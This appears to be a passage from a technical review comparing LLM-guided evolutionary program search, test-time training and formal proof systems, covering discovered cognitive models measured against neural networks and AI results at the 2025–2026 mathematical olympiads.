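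The complete CodeEvolve system had the best peak result on every problem tested. It was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve's original score for packing 32 circles in a square. With 26 circles, the plainer evolutionary search needed more than twice as many evaluations to reach the same score. On the 32-circle problem, the search beat AlphaEvolve when the model was shown other successful programs, but not when it was shown only a program's ancestors. Given the same model and budget as two other open systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems.

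The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Assumpção and colleagues report their most detailed ablations on circle packing, where Gideoni and colleagues also found random sampling worse than ShinkaEvolve. The studies also used different models. CodeEvolve's ablations used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, and a weaker model may need more help from the search. ShinkaEvolve's best packing of 26 circles scored 2.616 with that model and 2.636 with Gemini 2.5 models in Gideoni and colleagues' study, though the settings also differed. Developers also know their own system better than its rivals, which may have helped CodeEvolve in the comparison.

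The cheaper model was still good value. It beat AlphaEvolve's score for 26 circles after about 900 calls, at a cost of $6, while Gemini 2.5 needed about 400 calls and $35. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar ratio of calls. Across the nine problems, the cheaper model had the better result on four and Gemini on five.

*DeltaEvolve* (2026) isolates the effect of choosing which earlier programs go in the prompt. It compares a standard AlphaEvolve-style search with one that hides the scores and one that picks the earlier programs at random. Choosing good programs mattered more than showing their scores, and performance collapsed when the choices were random. This seems to conflict with the success of sequential sampling, which also chooses at random. Sequential sampling may tolerate random choices because it draws only on the latest round and restarts often, which would limit the damage from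 a run of bad choices, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) supports the sceptical side. It compares several search frameworks, including CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and tests additions such as written records of each island's hypotheses and plans. On held-out data, the best program from every controlled variant scored between 0.857 and 0.877. Every type of framework reached that range, so the choice of framework seems to matter little on that benchmark.

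### Changing the formulation

Gideoni and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the problem given to the search. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Both start at or below zero, and each stays at or above zero beyond some distance. The task is to find a function that minimizes the product of the two distances.

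Mathematicians had built such functions from four terms and obtained 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines kept the four terms and adjusted their coefficients, which lowered the result to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms. They also rescaled the polynomials in those terms, because the largest would otherwise have a leading coefficient of 2^28, about 268 million, and numbers that large cause rounding errors. With the new formulation and the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, so the reformulation lowered the result about 20 times as much as the earlier search had.

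Every four-term function is also an eight-term function whose last four coefficients are zero, so the best eight-term function must be at least as good as the best four-term one. A search limited to four-term functions could not have found the best eight-term function.

Gideoni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse by artificially narrowing three problems. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods packed 26 circles with the same total radius of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the limit. When functions could have only ten steps, all three reached 0.3824 on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the best known result was 0.3809. On the third problem, ShinkaEvolve scored 0.868 and the baselines scored 0.867.

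These tests show that different methods reach the same limit when the search space is small. They are weaker evidence about large spaces, where a method may never get near the limit. In the nine-problem comparison, the two problems on which all three methods tied require only 3 and 32 numbers. AlphaEvolve's clearest leads are on the kissing number and on sums and differences of sets, which have far larger search spaces.

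FunSearch's record on admissible sets is an independent example. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with a leading conventional solver, running 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The table gives the largest full-size set each method found among the five cases the researchers tried.

| Method | Standard formulation | With extra restrictions |
|---|---|---|
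| Conventional solver | 126 vectors | 330 vectors |
| FunSearch | 792 vectors | 3,003 vectors |

The solver's extra restrictions came from mathematicians who had studied smaller cases, and FunSearch's came from the symmetry that the researchers noticed in one of its programs. Both sets of restrictions shrank the search space, and the results improved. A good formulation can therefore widen a search to include better answers or narrow it to exclude unpromising ones. In all these experiments, a person had to know which change to make.

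### Hints in the prompt

People can also help by giving the model advice. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result and advice to place circles at corners and edges and to use particular optimisation routines. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt, and it found the best known packing every time. With a prompt that only described the task, it did so in one of three runs.

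The same advice made the baselines worse. Random sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling fell from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt after watching which mistakes their system made. If so, a method that makes different mistakes would gain little from it. But in an earlier version of the study, random sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples after the researchers supplied an exact routine for calculating the largest possible radii.

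Comparisons between systems that use different prompts can measure the advice in the prompts instead of the search. This applies to AlphaEvolve, because Georgiev and colleagues found that it worked much better for expert users. Novikov and colleagues improved its results on some matrix sizes by putting their own ideas into the starting program, such as adding randomness to the evaluation. They did not need to do this to find the 48-multiplication method.

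Some of this knowledge can come from the literature without an expert. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes DeepEvolve, which adds automated literature research to code evolution. On a molecular prediction task, evolution alone raised the starting program's score from 0.791 to 0.797, while evolution with literature research raised it to 0.815. On a circle-packing task, the research raised the best score from 2.735 to 2.981. These gains suggest that the model's own knowledge limited the search, at least on these two tasks.

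### Training the model during the search

In the experiments so far, the model's weights stay fixed, and information from earlier attempts reaches the model only through its prompts. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead train the model on its own attempts at a single problem. They argue that learning has often overtaken search in the history of AI, as it did in Go, and may do so here too.

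TTT-Discover runs for 50 steps. At each step the model makes 512 attempts, an evaluator scores them, and the method adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many attempts start from an earlier solution. The method favours solutions that have already led to a high score, with a bonus for those it has rarely used. A run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which is the wrong aim for setting a record. A model that scores 1 every time has a higher average than one that scores 5 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest, but only the second can beat a record of 4. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead maximise the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the score and β sets how much extra weight high scores get. With β = 1, the first model gets 1 by this measure and the second gets about 2.8.

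The TTT-Discover paper compares TTT-Discover with plain sampling and OpenEvolve, giving all three the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 25,600 attempts. It also runs TTT-Discover on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for comparison with ThetaEvolve, a similar system that trains during the search.

| Method | Model | Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) |
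|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover | Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| ThetaEvolve | a variant of Qwen3-8B | not reported | 1.50681 | 0.9468 |
| AlphaEvolve, later results | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |

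With the larger model, TTT-Discover beat both plain sampling and OpenEvolve on all three problems and set new records on two. Plain sampling did surprisingly well on Erdős's problem, where it beat both AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, but it lost to OpenEvolve on the other two. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many of the model's replies ran out of space.

The trained Qwen3-8B beat plain sampling from the much larger gpt-oss-120b on both autocorrelation inequalities, but the untrained larger model did better on Erdős's problem. Training can sometimes make up for using a weaker model, but three problems are too few to predict when. TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B also did slightly better than ThetaEvolve, although it made fewer attempts and used a reportedly weaker model.

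Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured a much larger effect on GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. In one competition, the best of 25,600 plain samples took 5,390 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, the best human entry took 1,371, and TTT-Discover's entry took 1,161. In a second competition, TTT-Discover again did much better than plain sampling but no better than the best human entry. Plain sampling neither trains the model nor reuses earlier solutions, so these comparisons measure the combined effect of both.

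Training also takes extra computation, so matching the number of attempts does not match the total computation. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) raises this objection to the comparison with plain sampling. In its own experiments, on coding tasks where most attempts receive an informative score, one or two training steps worked best and more made the model worse. These experiments used 320 attempts, compared with 25,600 for TTT-Discover, and a more standard training method. The paper attributes the different outcomes mainly to how often attempts earn a useful score, and suggests that long training helps when such scores are rare.

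### Proof search with parts removed

The most informative ablation in proof search comes from AlphaProof Nexus. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran three simpler versions of their system on the nine Erdős statements that the full system had proved. In the most basic version, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently, each revising a proof in response to Lean's error messages. The second version adds AlphaProof, the third instead adds the shared database of rated sketches, and the full system has both.

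The basic version proved all nine statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues detail the trade-off between cost and success for six of them. On problems 125 and 138, the full system cost a fifth to a half as much as the versions without a shared database, but it was about half as cost-efficient on the other four. Adding only AlphaProof made little difference on four problems and saved money on two. AlphaProof cost about $60 per problem.

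The choice of problems favours the full system, which had already proved every statement in the test. The comparison could therefore reveal statements that only the full system could prove, but not statements that only the basic version could prove. The basic version still proved all nine, which is strong evidence that the full system's additional parts were not essential. The cost figures are less certain, because costs vary greatly between runs and the full system had only ten runs per problem.

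Changing the model had a far greater effect. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the same basic loop with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and neither proved any of the nine statements. AlphaProof's own tree search, without a general language model, also proved none, despite its extensive training in Lean.

By contrast, AlphaGeometry's score can be matched without a language model. Its engine alone solves 14 of the 30 olympiad problems, the solver based on Wu's algebraic method solves 21, and adding points at random matches AlphaGeometry's 25. Random additions can work in plane geometry because one useful point is often enough, but a random lemma is very unlikely to help with an Erdős problem.

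### What stronger models make unnecessary

Together, these experiments suggest that stronger models reduce the value of elaborate search methods. FunSearch could not find a full-size admissible set without evolution, even with millions of samples. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, sequential sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve after $20 of spending. Tsoukalas and colleagues built their full system for Erdős problems because, when they planned the work, simple loops were still doing poorly on competition mathematics. They credit the basic version's later success to better language models and Lean's feedback, and they expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink.

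This trend is not yet established, because the studies differ in their problems and budgets as well as their models. A cleaner test would run one search, with and without its evolutionary parts, on a series of increasingly strong models. Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve on six models without retuning it, but did most of their detailed ablations on one. The evolutionary parts also still help on some hard problems, such as Erdős problem 125. The parts that have held up best are simple: repeated attempts, an evaluator, and a way for the model to see what went wrong.

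None of these experiments measures what is lost by requiring an explicit format. Every version of every system had to produce code, a mathematical object or a Lean proof, so there was no unrestricted network for comparison. TTT-Discover comes closest to the methods Sutton favours because it stores what it learns in a network's weights, but it uses those weights only to find a solution, which is still explicit.

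The uncertainty inequality does show that a particular explicit format can make results worse. Limiting the answer to four terms restricted how well every search method could do, and more computation could not have made up for it. The solution was a more general format that was still explicit. This is consistent with the version of the bitter lesson in which specific human choices are the problem and general structure is acceptable.

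More general formats also have a drawback, because the best answers can become very long. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the best human construction was a function with 51 steps. AlphaEvolve's had 95, and TTT-Discover's has 600. On the first autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover's record is a function with 30,000 steps, compared with 1,319 for AlphaEvolve's. A computer can check these functions as easily as short ones, but a list of 30,000 numbers explains much less than a theory would.

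## Comparisons of discovered programs with neural networks as models of data

When a discovered program is a theory of some data, researchers can compare it directly with a neural network by scoring both on the same held-out data. Some of the closest comparisons come from psychology and neuroscience, where the data are choices that people and animals make in simple learning experiments. Researchers have long written models of these choices by hand. Neural networks usually predict the choices better than these models but do not explain them, whereas a discovered program might both predict the choices well and explain them.

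### The share of the gap closed

Suppose a hand-made model scores H on held-out data, a discovered program scores E and an unrestricted network scores N. The program closes this share of the gap between the other two:

(E − H) / (N − H)

In an invented example, the hand-made model scores 0.62, the program 0.66 and the network 0.67. The program closes 0.04 of the 0.05 gap between the hand-made model and the network, a share of 0.8, where 1 would mean that it matches the network. The format cost, N − E, is the remaining 0.01.

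The share depends on the hand-made model as well as the program. If the hand-made model improved to 0.65, the same program would close only half of the gap, although the format cost would still be 0.01. The share is also unstable when the network barely beats the hand-made model, and meaningless when the network does worse. With scores of 0.62 for the hand-made model, 0.63 for the program and 0.61 for the network, the share is −1, even though the program is the best of the three.

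A common score for models of choice is the normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to a subject's actual choices. A model that assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two actual choices scores 0.6, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. Random guessing scores 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four. A small difference in score compounds over a long session, so over 100 choices a model that scores 0.67 gives the whole sequence about 4.5 times the probability that a model scoring 0.66 does.

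### FunSearch applied to human and animal choices

In a bandit task, a subject repeatedly chooses among a few options with changing rewards. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to write programs that predict such choices. They ran the adapted system, CogFunSearch, on data from people choosing among four options, rats choosing between two ports and fruit flies choosing between two odours. An unsigned summary on the website Deep Paper lists 862 people, 20 rats and 347 flies.

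Each program receives the previous choice, its reward and stored variables that serve as memory. It returns updated variables and a probability for each possible next choice. A typical hand-made model keeps a value for each option and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. If the value is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the new value is 0.6. In CogFunSearch, the language model writes the rule, and an ordinary optimiser fits the learning rate and other settings to each subject.

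Held-out testing takes place at two levels, across subjects and across sessions. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure, which they adopted for a later system, in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. The search uses only half of the subjects, and the program is then tested on the other half to see whether it works for new individuals. For each subject, the optimiser fits the program's settings on the even-numbered sessions and tests them on the odd-numbered ones, then does the reverse. The second half of the subjects play no part in choosing the program, so lucky selection cannot inflate its final score.

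CogFunSearch's programs beat the best hand-made model for all three species, but accounts differ on how they compare with neural networks. In *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior*, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) described a version tested only on rats, where a simple neural network significantly outperformed both the programs and the hand-made model. *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), a thread announcing the work on three species, calls the programs "on par" with a recurrent neural network, which carries a learned memory from one step to the next. Deep Paper reports that the programs closed most of the gap but that the networks kept a slight edge. Kasenberg's team, which includes many of the same researchers, wrote in 2026 that earlier searches with language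 models had not matched networks. The programs most likely closed a share of the gap between 0.5 and 1, with a small but positive format cost.

The programs also incorporated prior knowledge that was not available to the networks. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues found that prompts describing the data and suggesting a standard modelling framework led to better programs than uninformative prompts. A recurrent network usually starts from random weights and cannot use such prompts.

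### DataDIVER

Kasenberg and colleagues tried to close the remaining gap by replacing FunSearch with AlphaEvolve. Their system, DataDIVER, runs two searches with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each for up to 100,000 steps. The first search rewards only prediction. The second starts with the programs from the first that best trade off prediction and simplicity, and rewards simplicity as long as prediction stays above a chosen minimum.

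The comparisons used five datasets: bandit tasks for people, rats and flies, a task in which monkeys chose among three images, and a two-step task for rats, in which each choice leads by chance to one of two outcomes, which then determines the probability of a reward. The table compares the programs from the first search with hand-made models and recurrent networks on held-out subjects. The differences are in percentage points of normalised likelihood, averaged over three runs, and the last column is calculated from them.

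| Dataset | Program minus hand-made model | Program minus network | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, four options | +5.8 | −0.9 | 0.87 |
| Rats, two ports | +0.50 | no significant difference | – |
| Flies, two odours | +0.51 | +0.14 | 1.4 |
| Monkeys, three images | +0.47 | +1.0 | – |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 | 1.1 |

For people, the network beat the hand-made model by 6.7 points, and the program closed 5.8 points of that gap. The share of the gap closed has no useful meaning for monkeys, because the network did worse than the hand-made model. Across all five datasets, the average difference between programs and networks was 0.05 points. Kasenberg and colleagues believe this is the first time purely symbolic models have matched networks on data of this kind.

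However, the programs drew on more data than the networks. Data from the first half of the subjects determined only the networks' size, learning rate and stopping point, and their weights were then trained only on sessions from the second half. The programs carried over a complete rule from the first half and needed only a few settings for the new subjects. A closer comparison would train a network on the first half and then adjust it to each new subject.

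The networks and the program search also used different amounts of computation. Each network had a single recurrent layer with at most 128 units, or roughly 50,000 weights. For each dataset, Kasenberg and colleagues tried 72 combinations of size, learning rate and random seed, with 100,000 training steps each. The program search made a great many calls to a large language model, and the evaluator had to refit each new program to the subjects. If the budget includes the language model's training, as the definition of format cost requires, the programs used far more computation. The result shows that discovered programs can match small, standard networks, but not whether they would match the best network trained with the same resources.

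The chosen settings hint at the effect of scale. On three of the datasets, the networks did best when training stopped within the first 200 steps, which suggests that further training made them fit noise. For monkeys, the best network had two units, and Kasenberg and colleagues attribute its poor result to the smaller dataset. For people, the best stopping point was step 99,800 of 100,000. That network may still have been improving, and if so, longer training would have increased its advantage over the discovered program beyond 0.9 points.

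This pattern is weak evidence that networks gain more from data than programs do, because the datasets differ in species, task and number of options as well as in size. A proper test would repeat the comparison on increasing amounts of data from one task. Kasenberg and colleagues did not report such a test.

### The cost of a readable program

The programs that match the networks are explicit but hard to read. On average, they have 2.7 times as many lines as the hand-made models and 3.2 times as many stored variables. They also have 12.7 times the Halstead effort, an estimate of how much work it takes to understand a program. It is calculated from the number of different operators n₁ (such as + and =), the number of different operands n₂ (variables and constants), and the total number of times each type appears, N₁ and N₂:

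effort = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂) × (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)

The rule v = v + a × (r − v) moves a value v towards a reward r at a learning rate a. Ignoring the brackets, it uses four operators once each and three operands five times in total, so its effort is about 84. The rule v = r, which replaces the old value with the latest reward, has an effort of about 2.4. Kasenberg and colleagues found they could reduce the human programs' rule for the chosen option to v = r. The effort measure counts only symbols, so misleading variable names would not change it.

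DataDIVER's second search sets three minimum levels of predictive performance. Each level is a fraction of the best program's improvement over the hand-made model. It is calculated like the gap-closed measure, but with the best program in place of the network.

| Minimum share of the improvement kept | Average Halstead effort compared with the best-fitting programs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 75% | 14% |
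| 50% | 9.8% |

Most of the complexity therefore contributed little to prediction. The search could remove about 70% of the effort while losing at most a tenth of the improvement on the subjects it used. The programs with the lowest minimum were simpler than the hand-made models, with 59% of their effort. Of the 58 programs from both searches, 54 predicted held-out subjects significantly better than the hand-made models did.

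The programs that kept 90% of the improvement were often still too complicated for the researchers to understand fully, but they could readily understand those that had to keep only 50%. In the human data, a program that kept exactly half of the average improvement would be 2.9 points better than the hand-made model and 3.8 points worse than the network. It would close 43% of the gap between them, compared with 87% for the programs chosen only for prediction. In this example, requiring code loses 0.9 points relative to the network, and requiring code that people can easily follow could lose about four times as much.

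### Human knowledge as a starting point

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) tested a similar system, DisCo, with a smaller search budget. Each search generated 200 candidate models with Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model. The data came from 548 people in a planning task, 386 in a learning task and 1,358 in a memory task. The researchers held out a fifth of the participants in each task. For each remaining participant, the evaluator fitted a candidate model's settings on the first half of the trials and scored the model on the second half.

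Their score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines fit with a penalty for each adjustable setting. Lower values are better. For DisCo, the table shows averages over five searches. For the planning task, it uses the better hand-made model and the better of two hand-made starting points.

| Task | Hand-made model | DisCo, starting without a hand-made model | DisCo, starting from a hand-made model |
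|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.2 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

The discovered programs beat the hand-made models on all three tasks. Starting the search from existing theory helped with planning but led to worse programs for learning and memory. This partly supports Sutton's warning that built-in knowledge can hold a search back. But the search covered only 200 candidates, and a longer one might overcome a poor starting point.

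Kwon and colleagues compare DisCo only with hand-made models, so their scores cannot show how much of the gap between those models and neural networks DisCo closes. But DisCo includes checks that any such comparison needs, for networks as well as programs. It alters later data at random and rejects a program if its earlier predictions change, because that shows the program was using future outcomes. Such a program would score well without modelling the subject, which would make the loss from using an explicit format look smaller than it is. DisCo also rejects programs that read the choice they are supposed to predict.

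### Programs fitted to single mistakes

Bandit tasks have only a few options, so the probability of each choice is easy to score. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) models more complicated behaviour, the wrong answers that people gave to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Someone might answer wrongly by using the rightmost object in the grid when the rule calls for the rarest one.

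For each wrong answer a person produced, the method gives a language model that answer and a correct program for the puzzle. The model suggests small sets of edits to the program's lines. A separate program runs each edited version and keeps only those that reproduce the person's grid exactly.

This worked for 3,636 of 7,402 incorrect attempts (49%), with an average of about three line edits. LeGris and colleagues also tried every possible single-line edit to the hand-written programs, more than 16 million. These edits explained 26% of the attempts on those puzzles, while the language model explained 53%. The language model therefore greatly improved the search, much as it does in Levin's framework when the right program has several unusual parts.

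The language model sees each answer before it writes the program, so the 49% does not measure prediction. Researchers could use the programs to predict new answers, such as the same person's next attempt or other people's mistakes, and compare these predictions with a neural network's on the same data. LeGris and colleagues focus on explaining mistakes that people and AI models had already made. Half of the explained mistakes had two or more matching programs, and the data do not show which one, if any, corresponds to the rule the person used.

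The programs for wrong answers were usually shorter than the correct ones. On puzzles with hand-written solutions, they were 19% shorter on average, compared with 5% when the same method had to reproduce correct answers. The difference grew with the length of the solution. The statistical model predicts programs about 6% shorter for a 7-line solution and 16% shorter for a 28-line solution. LeGris and colleagues infer that people tend to adopt simpler rules when the correct one is complicated. However, the method's edits can never make a program longer, so it would miss mistakes that came from a more complicated rule.

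### Large networks trained on human behaviour

The recurrent networks in the DataDIVER study each learned a single task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a single model for many tasks, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on 10.7 million choices from more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants better than hand-made models designed for particular tasks.

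In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) measured how much this approach gains from scale by training 14 language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same choices. Their score is the negative logarithm of the normalised likelihood, averaged over tasks, so lower is better. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524, which means it gave the actual choices an average probability of about 59%.

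Model size had little effect on scores for new participants in familiar experiments. Increasing one family of models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters improved the score by only 0.019, while training on the human choices improved it by an average of 0.188. Adding more data brought smaller and smaller gains, with four successive doublings improving the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

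Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments that the models had not seen. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely scored between 0.788 and 1.033, equivalent to average probabilities of about 45% and 36%. The largest model in each family did best, with no sign that the benefit of size was levelling off.

These results suggest that the disadvantage of an explicit format might stay small on a familiar task, because the network's score is barely changing and programs could catch up. The results are less encouraging for new tasks, because a DataDIVER program applies to one experiment, and Kasenberg and colleagues found that different datasets led to quite different programs. A network trained on many experiments can make predictions for a new one immediately, whereas DataDIVER would need a new search. Nobody in these studies searched for a single program that covers many experiments.

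Oh and Gobet mention one direct comparison between programs and a large network. GeCCo, a system that prompts a language model to write cognitive models as code, matched or exceeded both the best hand-made models and Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters. If that result holds up, GeCCo's programs close the whole gap to Centaur. But Centaur predicts 160 experiments with a single set of weights, and a network trained for just one of them might predict that one better.

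Randomness in people's choices limits how well any model can predict them. Oh and Gobet regard their networks as estimates of this limit, which they call the noise ceiling. A program that reaches the true ceiling loses no accuracy to its format, since no network could beat it. However, a network's score may underestimate the ceiling, because a better network may exist. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) compares a small model with Centaur and with architectures such as transformers, and reports that the small model predicts human choices in held-out sessions better than several baselines. The small model relies on learned weights, so it is not a discovered program, but its success is a reason not to assume that the largest network is the best possible one.

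A network can also score well for reasons that don't belong in a theory. Other researchers had found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy in some experiments when given only a person's past choices. Oh and Gobet tested their own networks for this by hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback in 27 experiments. The networks lost about 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so they had been using that content, at least when they had it.

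Very large datasets on a single task would be a harder test for programs. Oh and Gobet describe a network that learned from about 13,000 decisions between gambles and captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. Another network learned from 82.8 million moves in a board game and revealed systematic failures in a hand-made model of the players. Both comparisons are between a network and theories made by people, and neither includes a discovered program.

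### Rules of games as code

The rules of a game or simulated environment are also a theory of data. A language model can write them as a program that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. Such a program is often called a code world model. An evaluator can replay recorded games to check whether the program reproduces every position. Search software can then use the program to look several moves ahead.

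A natural baseline for a discovered program is the same language model choosing moves directly. This comparison tests more than the format, because only the program is paired with search software. In tic-tac-toe, the software can use a program with the correct rules to examine every possible continuation, while a language model choosing directly has to track the rules and the consequences of each move by itself. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would need to give the same search software to a network that had learned the rules from the same recorded games.

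Explicit programs should have an advantage over neural networks when the rules are short and exact, as in most board games. Their weakness is likely to be rare cases. In chess, a pawn may capture another pawn en passant only immediately after the other pawn's two-square advance. A program without this rule would still reproduce every game in which no such capture occurs. A network trained on the same games would have no better evidence for the rule, although either could benefit from a language model that had already learned the rules of chess. For environments with friction, weather or other players, the rules may be long, and exact agreement with recorded data is not a realistic test.

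### Equations and maps

Recall is a bigger problem when the search is for equations. A language model that receives data on two masses, the distance between them and the force between them can write down Newton's law of gravitation from memory. The law would then extrapolate better than a network trained only on those measurements, but this would not show that the search can discover anything. Researchers can make recall less useful by rearranging a known law into an unfamiliar form or generating data from a law with an invented extra term. They can then test the equation the search finds outside the range of the original measurements, where a network is most likely to fail.

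Kwon and colleagues cite LLM-SR, a system that searches for equations with a language model, as evidence that scientific knowledge can guide the search towards equations that generalise better. This knowledge also makes format cost harder to measure, because if the network learns only from the new data, the equation has an advantage unrelated to its format. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes SPICE, a system that reduces this advantage. As a step towards readable equations, SPICE first fits recurrent networks to behavioural data to capture the hidden dynamics, so the network and the equations can start from the same measurements.

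Researchers can keep the final test data out of the search entirely. In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms*, Lou, Luo and Meng (2026) evolved a program that divides a map into regions, each with its own relationship between the variables. For example, rainfall might predict crop yields differently in the mountains and on the coast. The researchers ran the search only on simulated maps whose true regions they knew, then applied the finished program unchanged to 11 real datasets on climate, health, hydrology and politics.

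The evolved program outperformed four classical methods and the hand-made program the search started from on real data. Those data played no part in the evolution, so this is good evidence that the program generalises. But Lou and colleagues describe comparisons only with conventional algorithms, so the study provides no estimate of format cost.

### Where the comparison is missing

None of these studies compares a discovered program with a network on photographs, ordinary language or a whole science. DataDIVER's tasks were favourable to explicit formats. Its programs receive only a few numbers at each step, such as the last choice and its reward, while a photograph contains millions. Experts had also already built good models for each of its five datasets, so the language model had plenty of relevant ideas to recombine. In image recognition, no hand-made model comes close to a modern network,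 so a discovered program would have to improve on the hand-made models by much more to match the network.

A theory of a whole science would also have to connect many experiments. Even within reward learning, Kasenberg and colleagues made a separate program for each of five datasets, combining that dataset's discovered mechanisms by hand. An explicit theory of learning would need an account of what the five programs have in common and why they differ.

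## Comparisons of formal proof search with plain-language reasoning

Mathematics allows a second test of format cost, because an AI system can attempt the same problem in Lean or in ordinary prose. Prose proofs are already fairly explicit, since people can read them and argue about each step, but no program can reliably check them. A model writing prose can also skip routine steps and use a concept without first defining it in code. The format cost of Lean is the share of problems that a model can solve in prose but not in Lean on the same budget.

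### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

Formal systems were ahead in 2024, when AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points at the IMO after experts had translated the problems into formal language. In 2025, two general language models scored 35 points each with proofs written in prose. Google DeepMind (2025) entered one of them, a version of Gemini Deep Think, which read the problems in ordinary language and worked within the contest's limit of four and a half hours a session. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

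An experimental OpenAI model got the same score in a test the company ran itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or software tools. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the IMO had invited the company to a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language.

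Formal provers also improved in 2025. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the six Olympiad problems and that ByteDance solved four, though people had to write the questions in a form the systems could handle. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, nobody needed to check its system's proofs by hand.

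| System, 2025 | Format | Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think | prose | 35 of 42 points | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model | prose | 35 of 42 points | three former IMO medallists |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean | 5 of 6 problems | Lean |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean | 4 of 6 problems | Lean |

Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, so Aristotle matched the best prose systems. This suggests that having to write proofs in Lean reduced its performance only slightly, if at all, on these problems. But OpenAI did not disclose its costs, so nobody can compare the systems on equal budgets. One contest also has too few problems to reveal a modest difference.

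By July 2026 the contest was too easy to separate the best systems. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), based on an AFP report, lists perfect scores for models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants scored as high. The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a fixed deadline without human help. An investor also reported perfect scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, a start-up that builds a Lean prover. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the contest's organisers graded only the two Chinese entries, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the other four.

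### A disproof written in prose

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a problem Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

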